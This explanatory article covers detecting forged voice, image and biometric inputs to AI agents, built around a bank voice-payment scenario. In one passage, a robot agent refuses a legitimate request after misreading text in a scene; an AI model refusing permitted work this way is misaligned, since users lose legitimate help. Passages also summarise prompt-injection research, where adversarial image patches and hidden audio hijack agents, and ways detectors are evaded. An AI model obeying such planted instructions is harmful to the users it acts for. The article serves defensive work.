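# Detecting manipulated voice, image and biometric inputs to AI agents

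## What the filters are meant to catch

An AI agent takes in inputs, decides what to do, and acts through tools such as payments, messages or device controls. Many agents now accept audio and images as well as text, and some use biometric samples to check identities. People can forge all of these inputs, and one defence is a detector that examines the audio, image or biometric sample before the agent acts on it.

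Suppose a caller to a bank's telephone voice agent sounds exactly like a customer of twenty years, gives that customer's name and asks the agent to send £4,000 to a new payee. The agent could make the payment, but two other components help determine whether it should. A signal filter analyses the audio and returns a score for how likely it is that someone has manipulated it, but does not stop the payment itself. A gate then allows, delays, escalates or refuses the payment, based on that score together with the size of the payment, the payee and whatever else the bank knows.

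Banks already run the parts of this case, though mostly not together. Alpha Bank in Greece has an AI assistant on its customer service line, but it only finds out what callers want and passes them to an adviser, according to Cyprus Mail's *Alpha Bank expands AI partnership with ElevenLabs for voice banking* (2026). Customers of Zopa, a British digital bank, can tell an AI assistant aloud to send money to a friend, as Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (September 2026) reported. Starling Bank's assistant prepares a spoken payment inside the bank's app, and the customer authorises it with a tap on the screen, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant*. Backbase, a Dutch company that sells agents to banks, lets each bank choose which actions the agents may take and where a member of staff must approve, according to The Paypers' *Backbase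 rolls out Conversational Banking*. Consequential requests also need the customer's explicit confirmation. A caller on an ordinary phone line has no screen to tap, so the bank has to rely more on the sound of the call.

Impersonation is not hard. Attackers can now clone a voice live during a call and so answer questions as they come, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*. According to the same article, Fideuram, an Italian private bank, reportedly lost $108 million after a WhatsApp message in the chief executive's name and a follow-up call in an AI imitation of a lawyer's voice. The call deceived people rather than an AI agent, which is typical of the evidence in this field. Most of it comes from speech, face and media forensics, and few studies place a filter in front of an agent that takes actions.

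### Four kinds of manipulation

A cloned version of a familiar voice on a bank's phone line is a deepfake, meaning audio, image or video that AI has generated or altered to pass for real. The person never spoke those words or, in the case of a picture, the scene never looked like that. Phone agents are badly exposed because a call gives them little besides a voice to go on. Agents that accept pictures have a similar problem. Zopa's customers can photograph a bill and ask the assistant to deal with it, so a forger could alter the account number in the picture.

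A thief can also deceive an agent without using AI. In a presentation attack, someone presents a working sensor with something false, such as a printed photo, a mask or a recording played into the microphone. Agents that check identities, for instance before opening an account, face this attack most directly. A common defence is liveness detection, which tests whether a sample comes from a living person present at the time of capture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* treats liveness detection as only a subset of presentation attack detection. The distinction matters because an attack can use a living finger. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing these defences, counts deliberately altered fingerprints among the attacks.

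In biometric data injection, the attacker bypasses the sensor and replaces its data stream with other data before the system extracts any features from it. A European technical specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), gives the example of a virtual webcam, a program that the computer treats as a camera, feeding a deepfake video of the victim into a remote identity check. CEN's definition also covers unmodified samples, so an attacker could feed in an old, real video of the victim, and a filter that looks for signs of synthesis would have nothing to find. The exposed agents are those that verify people remotely, through a browser or phone app, because their operators do not control the camera.

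Standards for biometric data injection are new. CEN noted in 2024 that no national or international standard yet covered these attacks, although an ISO/IEC standard covered presentation attacks. CEN's specification was approved in Sweden in February 2026, according to the Swedish standards institute SIS's listing, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, has since added criteria for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

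The categories overlap because some describe how a sample was made and others describe how it reached the system. A cloned voice played through a loudspeaker into a microphone is both a deepfake and a presentation attack. If the same clone is sent into the system as data, bypassing the microphone, it is a deepfake delivered by biometric data injection. A defence against one route may do nothing against the other.

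In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, sees or hears, so that the agent treats them as legitimate and follows them instead of its user's. The attacker need not impersonate anyone. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker controls outside material that the agent processes. It also describes attackers hiding instructions in images, video and sound.

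Browser and computer-use agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so a stranger's web page can attack them with an image. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, optimised a patch of an image so that an agent that saw it on screen would produce the attacker's command. They followed each attempt from the screenshot to the model's output to the execution of the command. Across 600 cases, 20.3% of attempts succeeded end to end. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies similar attacks through sound, which add a signal to the ordinary speech and background noise an agent receives. A person hears harmless noise, but the agent recovers an instruction from it.

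In both of these experiments, somebody tampered with the pixels or the waveform, so a signal filter has something to detect. An agent can also misjudge text when nothing has been tampered with. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera, controlled by an agent running on GPT-4o. When a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, the agent ignored a handwritten warning nearby that the paint was still wet and moved the toy. In another trial, the nearby object was an artwork containing the words "stop look around", and the agent raised a safety alert and refused a legitimate request. Both scenes were real and the camera was working, so a score for signal manipulation could not have distinguished the two texts. Ignoring all text that did not come from the user would not have helped either, because the paint warning deserved attention.

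### Three separate questions

Before the bank transfers the £4,000, it needs to know whether the signal is genuine, whether it comes from the right person, and whether that person may order the transfer. These questions roughly match NIST's terms authenticity, authentication and authorisation. Authenticity is the property that data originated from its purported source. Authentication is the process by which people prove control of the authenticators bound to their account. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. Authenticity is the loosest match, because a signal filter looks for traces of manipulation and does not establish where a recording came from.

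A good result on one check cannot replace the others. A signal filter tests whether the sound is genuine, but it has no information about whose account the caller wants to use. Speaker verification checks whether a voice matches an enrolled person. It does not by itself check whether the voice is synthetic, so a good clone, which is built to match, may pass. Neither check establishes whether the customer may make the payment, which depends on the bank's rules and the customer's rights over the account.

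A thief might play the agent a recording of the customer saying "yes, please make that payment" on an earlier call. Because the words are the customer's own and unedited, a filter built to find synthetic speech may well return a low score. Speaker verification will correctly match the voice to the customer, so the thief could pass both checks. Some filters instead detect the traces that a loudspeaker leaves, and these might catch the replay, but this is a separate test, and a bank that has bought a filter for synthetic speech does not necessarily have it.

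A customer who can no longer speak because of illness may call using a synthetic voice. A filter that flags the call correctly identifies the voice as synthetic, but the caller is still the real customer and is entitled to pay a bill. A system that refuses calls based on the flag alone would lock out a legitimate customer.

A real voice from the right person doesn't show that the person has permission to give the order. An employee may be entitled to see a company's balance but not to make payments from it. Deception is harder to deal with when it happens before the user speaks to the agent. ITPro recounts the 2024 case of Arup, a British engineering firm, where an employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling £20 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Had that employee spoken the same orders to a payment agent, the voice would have been real and the employee's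 own, and the orders might well have been within the employee's powers. The agent's filter would never have examined the video call in which the employee was deceived.

Even confirming that a sample comes from the right person is harder under attack than ordinary accuracy figures suggest. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government systems, require that a biometric system wrongly match one person to another at most once in 10,000 comparisons. That limit assumes impostors who don't try to imitate anyone. For presentation attacks, the guidelines recommend that the system accept less than 7% of impostors' attempts in testing, a ceiling 700 times as high. They also note that biometric traits are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face. NIST therefore allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, something the user has, and rules out voice comparison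 entirely.

Banks do not have to follow a document written for government agencies. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Fortune, 2025).

### Counting the errors

A filter can miss a manipulated input or flag a bona fide one, meaning an input captured from the real person or scene and not manipulated. The filter gives each input a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more manipulated inputs through. The counts below are invented. They assume a filter has scored 200 manipulated and 1,000 bona fide recordings, each from 0 to 1.

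| Threshold | Manipulated, flagged | Manipulated, missed | Bona fide, flagged | Bona fide, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 60 | 10 | 990 |

The true positive rate is the share of manipulated inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of bona fide inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter flags 140 of 200 manipulated inputs (70%) and 10 of 1,000 bona fide inputs (1%). At a threshold of 0.3, it flags 98% of manipulated inputs but also 20% of bona fide ones.

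At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 10% of the fakes and flags 10% of the bona fide recordings. The error rate at the threshold where these two percentages match is called the equal error rate (EER), and lower is better. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector's performance in one number. It is a poor guide to running a bank's phone line, because few banks would want to challenge 10% of their genuine callers.

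The other common summary, AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random bona fide input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Using straight lines to connect the three rows of the table and the end points, where the filter flags nothing or everything, gives an AUC of about 0.96. Despite this high AUC, the filter misses three in ten fakes when false alarms are held to 1%.

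People who test liveness products use other names for the false positive rate and the miss rate. The false positive rate is called BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, and is the share of genuine users whom the system rejects as attacks. The miss rate is called APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, and is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. ISO/IEC requires testers to calculate APCER separately for each "species" of attack, meaning all the fakes made by one production method, such as a set of false fingerprints made in the same way from the same materials.

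The ISO/IEC standard gives an example of two systems that face ten species of attack. The first detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of the fakes from each species. Despite its higher average, the first system has an APCER of 100% for the tenth species, so an attacker who learns of that species can get in every time. ISO/IEC therefore considers the first system worse for security, unless something else keeps attackers from using the tenth species.

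The same reasoning limits what any test can show. ISO/IEC warns against assuming that error rates measured on one set of fakes hold for another. It notes that for fingerprints alone, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake from current materials, and a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations to the sensor. Even then, the error rates would not carry over to a new material.

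## How detectors examine speech

Suppose the caller who wants to move £4,000 says, "Hi, I need to pay a new builder today, please." The signal filter samples the sound, divides it into short frames and describes each frame with a set of numbers called features. A classifier turns the features into a score, which the system compares with a threshold.

Sampling turns the sound wave into a list of measurements, called samples. Speech detectors usually use 16,000 samples a second, enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Many accept only a fixed length of audio, commonly 64,600 samples, or just over four seconds. The software crops longer clips and repeats shorter ones until they reach that length. Detectors divide the audio into short frames, typically starting every 10 or 20 milliseconds, because speech changes too fast for one description to cover a whole word.

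### Spectral features designed by hand

In older detectors, engineers chose the features. Two popular sets are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) and linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC). To compute either, the software measures how much energy a frame has at each frequency, adds up the energy within a few dozen frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each total. A cosine transform then condenses these logarithms into about 20 numbers. The first few describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and later ones the finer ripples.

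MFCC and LFCC differ in where they place the frequency bands. MFCC uses mel bands, which approximate human hearing by being narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. If they cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, about half lie below 1,800 Hz. LFCC bands all have the same width, so half lie above 4,000 Hz. LFCC therefore keeps more detail at the high frequencies of hissing sounds such as "s", where synthesised speech often contains errors.

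*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) explains the physical causes of synthesisers' mistakes, sound by sound. The burst of air in a "p" or "t" lasts 5 to 20 milliseconds. A vocoder, the part of a synthesiser that produces the waveform, typically works from a spectrum averaged over 10 to 25 milliseconds, so it smears the burst. An "s" is random noise, to which vocoders may add faint regular tones that sound metallic. In "m" and "n", the nasal cavity cancels certain frequencies, and synthesisers often put the resulting gaps at the wrong frequencies. Synthesisers reproduce vowels well because vowels are regular and change slowly.

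A smeared "t" appears in the features as high-frequency energy that rises too gradually from frame to frame. But MFCC and LFCC discard phase (where each frequency is in its cycle), so a detector that uses only these features will miss a jump in phase between frames.

LFCC detectors did well on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech that provides the usual benchmarks. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) lists LFCC systems with equal error rates (EERs) from 1.9% to 5.0% on that edition. The paper's own network, also called AASIST, learned its features directly from the waveform and reached 0.83%. But its EER is 34.8% on In-The-Wild, a collection of deepfakes found online, according to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026). That paper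 attributes the higher error to the features having adapted to the few synthesisers in the training data.

### Features learned from real speech

Most current detectors take their features from a model pretrained on large amounts of real speech. A common choice is XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 436,000 hours of unlabeled recordings in 128 languages.

During this pretraining, one part of the network converts the waveform into a vector, or list of numbers, for each 20-millisecond frame. The training program hides some of the vectors. A transformer, a network in which every frame can use information from every other frame, then has to distinguish each missing piece from decoys taken from elsewhere in the recording. To do this well, the model has to encode how one sound runs into the next and how a particular voice continues. The finished model describes each frame with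 1,024 numbers.

Pretraining should help with unfamiliar fakes because the features do not depend on any particular synthesiser. A detector trained from scratch on six synthesisers can score well by recognising their six signatures, but a seventh may leave a different one. XLS-R learned its features from real speech alone. If those features capture real speech in enough detail, a new synthesiser's mistakes may produce unusual feature values even though the classifier was not trained on its output. The classifier also has less to learn from its small set of labelled fakes, so it is less likely to overfit to them.

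Nothing in pretraining rewards the model for preserving traces of synthesis, so it is a hypothesis that its features retain them. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled real and fake clips. The traces may also be in different layers. According to Beheshti and colleagues, early layers of such models mostly encode acoustic detail, middle layers encode speech sounds and intonation, and late layers encode linguistic content. They left XLS-R unchanged, trained a small classifier on features from four of its 24 layers, and reached an EER of 4.94% on In-The-Wild.

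Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, tested whether the AASIST detector improves when it uses features from XLS-R, a pretrained speech model. They trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on a 2021 set with telephone and internet transmission effects that the training data lacked. The equal error rate (EER) was 11.47% with AASIST's own features and 6.15% with XLS-R. When they added an attention layer and distorted the training clips with simulated channel noise, the rates fell to 7.65% and 0.82% respectively. Pretraining and distortion worked much better together than either did alone. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because XLS-R was pretrained on far more data and has about a thousand times as many parameters as AASIST.

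### How AASIST compares time and frequency

A fake may sound plausible at each moment but be inconsistent across the clip. To find such inconsistencies, AASIST builds two graphs, which are networks of connected points called nodes. Each node in the first graph summarises one part of the spectrum over the whole clip, and each node in the second summarises the whole spectrum at one moment. When XLS-R supplies the input, the "spectrum" is a list of learned features that do not correspond neatly to frequencies.

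In Tak and colleagues' version, the caller's clip becomes 201 frames of 1,024 features. The network compresses each frame to 128 numbers, treats the result as an image and shrinks it to a grid of 42 feature positions by 67 moments. The feature positions become the nodes of one graph, and the moments become the nodes of the other. In each graph, the network computes an attention weight for every pair of nodes, which sets how much one affects the other. It then discards the half of the nodes that it scores as least useful, leaving 21 feature nodes and 33 time nodes.

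Next, AASIST joins the two graphs and connects every feature node to every time node. An abrupt silence or an odd patch of high-frequency energy might each occur in genuine speech, but the joined graph lets the network take into account that they occur together. An extra "stack node" gathers information from all the others. Two copies of this stage run in parallel, and the network keeps the larger value at each position, so evidence found by either copy is kept. A final layer reduces the result to two numbers, one for bona fide speech and one for fake.

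Suppose the last layer gives the caller's clip 0.6 for fake and −0.4 for bona fide. The standard conversion turns the difference of 1.0 into a score of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The filter would flag the clip at a threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.8.

The graphs seem to add less accuracy than their complexity suggests, with most of it coming from the pretrained features. In *SpAArSIST*, Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) kept XLS-R and replaced AASIST with a plain average over the frames. The EER rose only from 4.49% to 4.72% on ASVspoof 5, the newest edition, and fell from 4.64% to 4.29% on In-The-Wild. They also noticed that common public versions of AASIST use a setting that makes the stack node's attention weights almost equal, so the node computes something close to an average.

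A good EER does not guarantee a usable threshold. One of Firc and colleagues' simplified versions had an EER of just 2.26% on In-The-Wild. Its weighted error score was 0.064 with the best threshold for that data, but 1.876, about 29 times as high, with the threshold set by taking its scores at face value. The detector ranked the clips well, but its scores had shifted on unfamiliar audio.

### Why a clone can pass speaker verification

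Speaker verification also turns a clip into numbers, but uses them to check whether the speaker is who they claim to be. A neural network converts the whole clip into one vector, called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever the words or the microphone, and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. A bank, for example, stores an embedding when a customer enrols and compares it with a new one on each call.

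The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To compute the similarity between two vectors, the system multiplies them number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The system accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

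Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three to show the problem. The customer's enrolled embedding is (3, 4, 0), and the bank accepts similarities above 0.7. The last column gives the score from a separate filter, which flags anything above 0.5 as synthetic speech.

| Caller | Embedding | Similarity to enrolled voice | Synthetic-speech score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, with a cold | (4, 3, 2) | 0.89 | 0.08 |
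| A clone of the customer | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A stranger's real voice | (4, 0, 3) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| A stock synthetic voice | (4, −1, 2) | 0.35 | 0.94 |

For the clone, the top of the fraction is 3×3 + 4×4 + 0×1 = 25. The lengths are 5 and about 5.10, so the similarity is 25/25.5, or 0.98. The clone matches better than the customer does. This can happen because the customer's voice varies with health, mood and age, while the clone copies a particular recording. Beheshti and colleagues note that current systems can clone a voice from as little as three seconds of audio.

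Raising the similarity threshold to 0.95 would not help, because the bank would reject its customer and still accept the clone. The speaker network has learned to discard whatever does not distinguish one person from another, and that may well include traces of synthesis. The filter for synthetic speech has the opposite limitation, since it gives both real voices low scores although only one is the customer's.

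### Which cues detectors use

A detector can separate the real and fake clips in a dataset without learning anything about synthesis. Real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 have much longer silences at the start and end than the fakes do. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reviews research showing that a model given only the length of the opening silence performs well above chance. Chhibber and colleagues report that silent stretches of the fakes in the same dataset contain samples of exactly zero, whereas real recordings contain faint room noise. An attacker could remove either clue by adding a second of background noise.

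Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They tested a detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST's predecessor, adding four seconds of noise to the start of each fake. The speech itself stayed the same, but the detector's error cost rose to about 67 times its original value. Training on a larger collection of speech reduced this increase to about twentyfold.

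Those ratios overstate the change because the original detection costs were tiny. The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.27. Rubio and colleagues trained another version on clips with trimmed silences and other distortions. Its cost rose only from 0.20 to about 0.29, so it was no better on the altered fakes and much worse on the unaltered ones. It did better when they added noise to both real and fake clips, with a cost of about 0.18 against 0.27. Removing the silence shortcut made the detector more stable, but it also showed that much of the excellent benchmark score had come from silence.

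Detectors with similar error rates can rely on quite different evidence. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers built on WavLM, another pretrained speech model, in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* For 100 recordings, they traced each score back to the moments that most affected it, and three researchers labelled what those moments contained. AASIST depended mostly on silence and background sound, while CA-MHFA responded to individual speech sounds and SLS to word boundaries and gaps in the spectrum. Natural breathing was one of the few cues that often pushed all three towards "bona fide".

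Staněk and colleagues then tested these explanations on the full evaluation set by replacing the features of silent frames with values close to the average for real silence. CA-MHFA hardly changed. AASIST's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but at its original threshold it now accepted 99.99% of the fakes. Almost all its scores had moved towards "bona fide", but the EER changed little because it depends on the order of the scores, which stayed nearly the same. The test shows how heavily a single threshold can depend on the background, although an attacker could not simply copy the method over a phone line because it changes features inside the detector.

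The speech itself also contains usable evidence. Chhibber and colleagues trimmed the silence from ASVspoof 2019 and trained separate detectors, each restricted to one class of speech sound. The detector for stops such as "p" and "t" had an EER of about 6.6%, and the one for vowels about 8.2%. The vowel detector did worst even though vowels are common and gave it plenty of training material, which fits the idea that synthesisers handle vowels best. But the gap is small, and the restriction was not strict, because each detector could use XLS-R features from anywhere in the clip.

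Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, studied how the importance of each sound changes with the synthesiser. In their WavLM detector, the importance of the vowel in "go" changed most, with the choice of synthesiser accounting for 13.5% of its variation. This is consistent with the weak result for vowels, because a sound's importance can vary a lot without that sound being the best evidence overall. The most revealing sounds also differed between speakers, and for 15 of 16 attacks the detector's scores differed between men and women. Taylor and colleagues caution that their method finds sounds associated with a score but does not prove that those sounds caused it. Still, the variation makes it unlikely that a bank could expose every clone by asking callers to say one particular phrase.

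### Phone lines, short clips and live calls

An ordinary phone line removes most sound above about 3,400 Hz, including much of the hiss in an "s". Older detectors often depended on high frequencies, but detectors with pretrained features rely mainly on the range from 100 to 2,400 Hz, according to research cited in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025). Rubio and colleagues likewise found that removing everything above 4,000 Hz raised their main detector's very small error score by only about a quarter, while removing everything below 2,000 Hz multiplied it by 34.

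Compression is a bigger problem. Phone and internet calls use codecs, programs that shrink audio by discarding detail, and the damage can resemble signs of synthesis. Staněk and colleagues found that all three of their detectors gave high fake scores to heavily compressed real speech, including speech that had passed through AMR, a codec for mobile calls. When they flattened the loudness of every clip to imitate this damage, AASIST flagged 8.4% of real clips, up from 4.1%, and CA-MHFA flagged 11.9%, up from 5.3%. AASIST missed only slightly more fakes than before, and CA-MHFA missed fewer. Lopez and colleagues saw the same pattern in ASVspoof 5, where one of their models recognised the fakes almost perfectly but made many errors on compressed real recordings. A bank using such a detector would challenge some real customers because they have a poor connection.

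Training on distorted audio can help. It kept the equal error rate of Tak and colleagues' best XLS-R detector at or below 1% in all seven transmission conditions, compared with a range of 0.26% to 7.84% without such training. Some developers also create extra fakes for training by passing real speech through neural codecs, which compress audio with components similar to those in synthesisers. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained this way may learn to treat the codec itself as a sign of fakery and flag real callers whose audio has passed through one.

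Short clips also limit the evidence. "Yes, go ahead" takes about a second and fills about 50 of the window's 201 frames. Repeating it four times fills the window but adds no new speech, and the phrase may contain few of the sounds that would reveal a particular synthesiser. An agent that asks for a one-word confirmation before a payment therefore gives the filter very little to examine when detection matters most. The agent could instead score everything the caller has said so far, but a short synthetic insertion would then affect the score less.

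On a live call, the filter also has to wait for speech to arrive. Lopez and colleagues simulated deployment by scoring 3.5-second windows of speech, each starting half a second after the last. A live filter working this way could give no score for the first 3.5 seconds of speech and would then update twice a second. Computation adds to the delay. Firc and colleagues report that the AASIST stage takes only about 7 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, but this excludes the much larger XLS-R.

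Frequent updates also create more chances for a false alarm. Ten seconds of speech gives 14 overlapping windows. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a real caller, and one flag is enough to stop the payment, the chance of stopping that caller is between 1% and 14%. The exact figure depends on how often errors coincide across windows, and neighbouring windows share six-sevenths of their audio. Averaging the scores would reduce these false alarms, but it would also make a clone that speaks for only two seconds harder to detect.

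## How detectors examine images, video and biometric samples

If the bank's agent texts the caller a link to a face check before paying the £4,000, it gets a video as well as a voice. A detector can search that video for pixel patterns left by a generator, seams around a pasted face, colours that flicker from frame to frame, and lip movements that do not match the sound. Other tests check whether the video came from a camera and whether a living person was in front of it.

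### Generator traces in pixels and frequencies

Image generators typically start from a small grid of values and enlarge it in steps, often doubling the width and height each time. One common method inserts a zero after every value and then runs a filter over the result to fill the gaps. Suppose part of an evenly lit cheek has the values 10, 10, 10, 10. Adding the zeros gives 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, which is the finest striped pattern pixels can form. A filter that fills each gap with half of the value on either side restores an even row of tens. But the generator learns its filters from data, and one that takes 40% from the left and 50% from the right would leave a faint stripe of 10, 9, 10, 9.

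*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) shows that GANs, an older family of image generators, generally leave traces when they enlarge a small image into a bigger one. Inserting zeros between the pixels copies the small image's spectrum into the high frequencies of the large one, and whatever the smoothing filter fails to remove appears as a faint checkerboard. A detector can look for this pattern in the frequency spectrum or in the pixels. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2023) uses the pixels, training a classifier on the differences between neighbouring pixels in each small block.

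Better generators leave weaker traces. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) found that smoother ways of enlarging the grid made the pattern less severe. Developers can also train a generator to remove the pattern. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes penalizing the generator during training when the spectrum of its output differs from that of real images. With a suitable penalty, the generator's filters can learn to cancel the high-frequency errors, according to *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021).

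Routine resizing and compression do similar damage. Halving the width of the cheek by averaging each pair of pixels turns 10, 9, 10, 9 into 9.5, 9.5, which removes the ripple. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) points out that compression programs discard fine detail first because viewers hardly miss it. These traces are in the fine detail. A picture that reaches the agent through a messaging app may have been both resized and compressed.

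### Seams around a pasted face

Face-swapping software usually finishes by pasting a generated face into a real frame. It mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

I = M · F + (1 − M) · B

A mask M blends the generated face F into the original frame B, with values that run from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. If a patch of skin has a brightness of 180 in F and 160 in B, the pixels halfway across the edge come out at 170, which looks smooth. But blending also averages the random grain of the two images. If the grain is independent and equally strong in both, its variance at the halfway point is 0.5² + 0.5², or half the usual amount, so the seam is a band with unusually little grain. The areas on either side of the seam may also differ in sharpness and colour.

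Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, argue that leading single-frame detectors rely mostly on such seams. They tested detectors on "self-blended" images, made without a generator by pasting a slightly altered copy of a real photo back onto the original. Although the detectors had never seen such images in training, two separated them from untouched images with a mean AUC above 0.97. In another test, the researchers brightened the face in real videos by 10% and pasted it back with a sharp edge, and one detector spotted nearly all of these edits. When they blurred the edge, the face had to be about 60% brighter for the detector to do as well.

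The researchers also retrained a detector with self-blended images labelled as real, so that it would learn to ignore seams. Its mean AUC over 15 datasets fell from 0.893 to 0.828. The loss is substantial, but 0.828 is still far better than guessing, so the detector must also have used evidence other than seams. One detector, FS-VFM, reacted much less to seams than the others.

A detector that looks for seams finds little when a generator creates the whole image. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector only on real photos and self-blended copies. It had an AUC of 0.98 on Diff2Lip, which pastes a new mouth into the frame, but only 0.55 on LivePortrait, which animates a portrait without pasting. Another leading detector scored 0.24 on wholly generated faces, so it usually rated the real face as more suspicious than the generated one. *TwinD* (2026) tries to cover both cases. It trains its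 detector to recognize pasting by blending an altered copy of a real frame into the original inside a round blob, so the training does not depend on any particular face-swapping program.

These detectors also crop the picture to the face before they examine it. A forger who pastes a new account number into a photo of a bill may well leave a seam, but a face detector would miss it, and an instruction typed on a web page has no seam to detect.

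*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) gives AUCs showing how three kinds of processing affect three face-swap detectors. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which makes the detector in the last row. They took the figures for the other two, SBI and MAT, from an earlier benchmark. SBI and MAT are both older designs, and SBI is trained on self-blended images.

| Detector | Original images | Shrunk to 128 pixels | JPEG compression | Face enhancement |
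|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.857 | 0.361 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| MAT | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| BitMind | 0.936 | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.996 |

Shrinking the images made SBI, the seam-based detector, worse than guessing, while MAT improved slightly. BitMind's detector held up better than SBI, but its score fell to about 0.51 on one combination of face-swapping program and photo collection. Enhancement, in which another neural network sharpens the face, improved BitMind's results, perhaps because the enhancer leaves its own traces. Because picture quality affects detectors differently, a bank has to test the one it uses on pictures like those its customers send.

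### Flicker and the missing heartbeat

*Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) reports flicker in generated video and offers a hypothesis for its cause. A camera records one continuous scene, so most colours change slowly. A program that animates a still photo draws each frame from the same picture plus a predicted movement, and the small colour errors in one frame may be unrelated to those in the next.

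One experiment used fakes made from 199 real videos, so the person, scene and movement stayed the same. When a program animated the face from the first frame alone, a detector could tell the fake from its source with an AUC of up to 0.931. When the program rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC was only 0.582. The test used just 32 to 34 clips of each kind, but the large difference suggests that flicker in such fakes comes from animating a still picture.

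Some researchers had taken similar signals for a missing heartbeat. Each beat pushes blood into the skin of the face, and blood absorbs green light, so the skin changes colour very slightly. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers the pulse from these changes. CHROM, a simple version, averages the red, green and blue values over the face in each frame, divides each by its average over time, and computes

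X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

S = X − αY

where α is the ratio of the variation in X to the variation in Y. Suppose α is 1. If the room gets 1% brighter, R, G and B all rise by 0.01, X and Y also rise by 0.01 each, and the change cancels out. If extra blood lowers only G by 0.01, X rises by 0.02 and Y falls by 0.01, so S rises by 0.03. The method suppresses changes in the lighting and keeps the pulse.

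Pulse-based detectors assume that a synthetic face has no pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi tested this on faces animated from a still photo, which have no source footage that could supply one. The pulse-measuring method CHROM separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.998, but it did equally well on the background, where there is no pulse to measure. RhythmFormer, which measures a pulse much better, reached only 0.869. Shuffling the frames reduced CHROM's AUC to 0.521, which shows that it relied on the order of the frames, and most of the evidence it used was at frequencies too high for a heartbeat. Hardly any fakes passed as real when an artificial pulse was added to their colour signals, but 97% passed when the fastest flicker was smoothed out. An attacker would have to do that smoothing in the video itself, not just in the extracted signal.

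The pulse is no more reliable as a cue in face swaps. Earlier research cited by Harraq and Aldwairi showed that a face swap can keep a valid pulse from the real person in the underlying footage. Claims about pulses are also hard to check because many deepfake datasets don't include measurements of the person's actual heartbeat, according to *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026).

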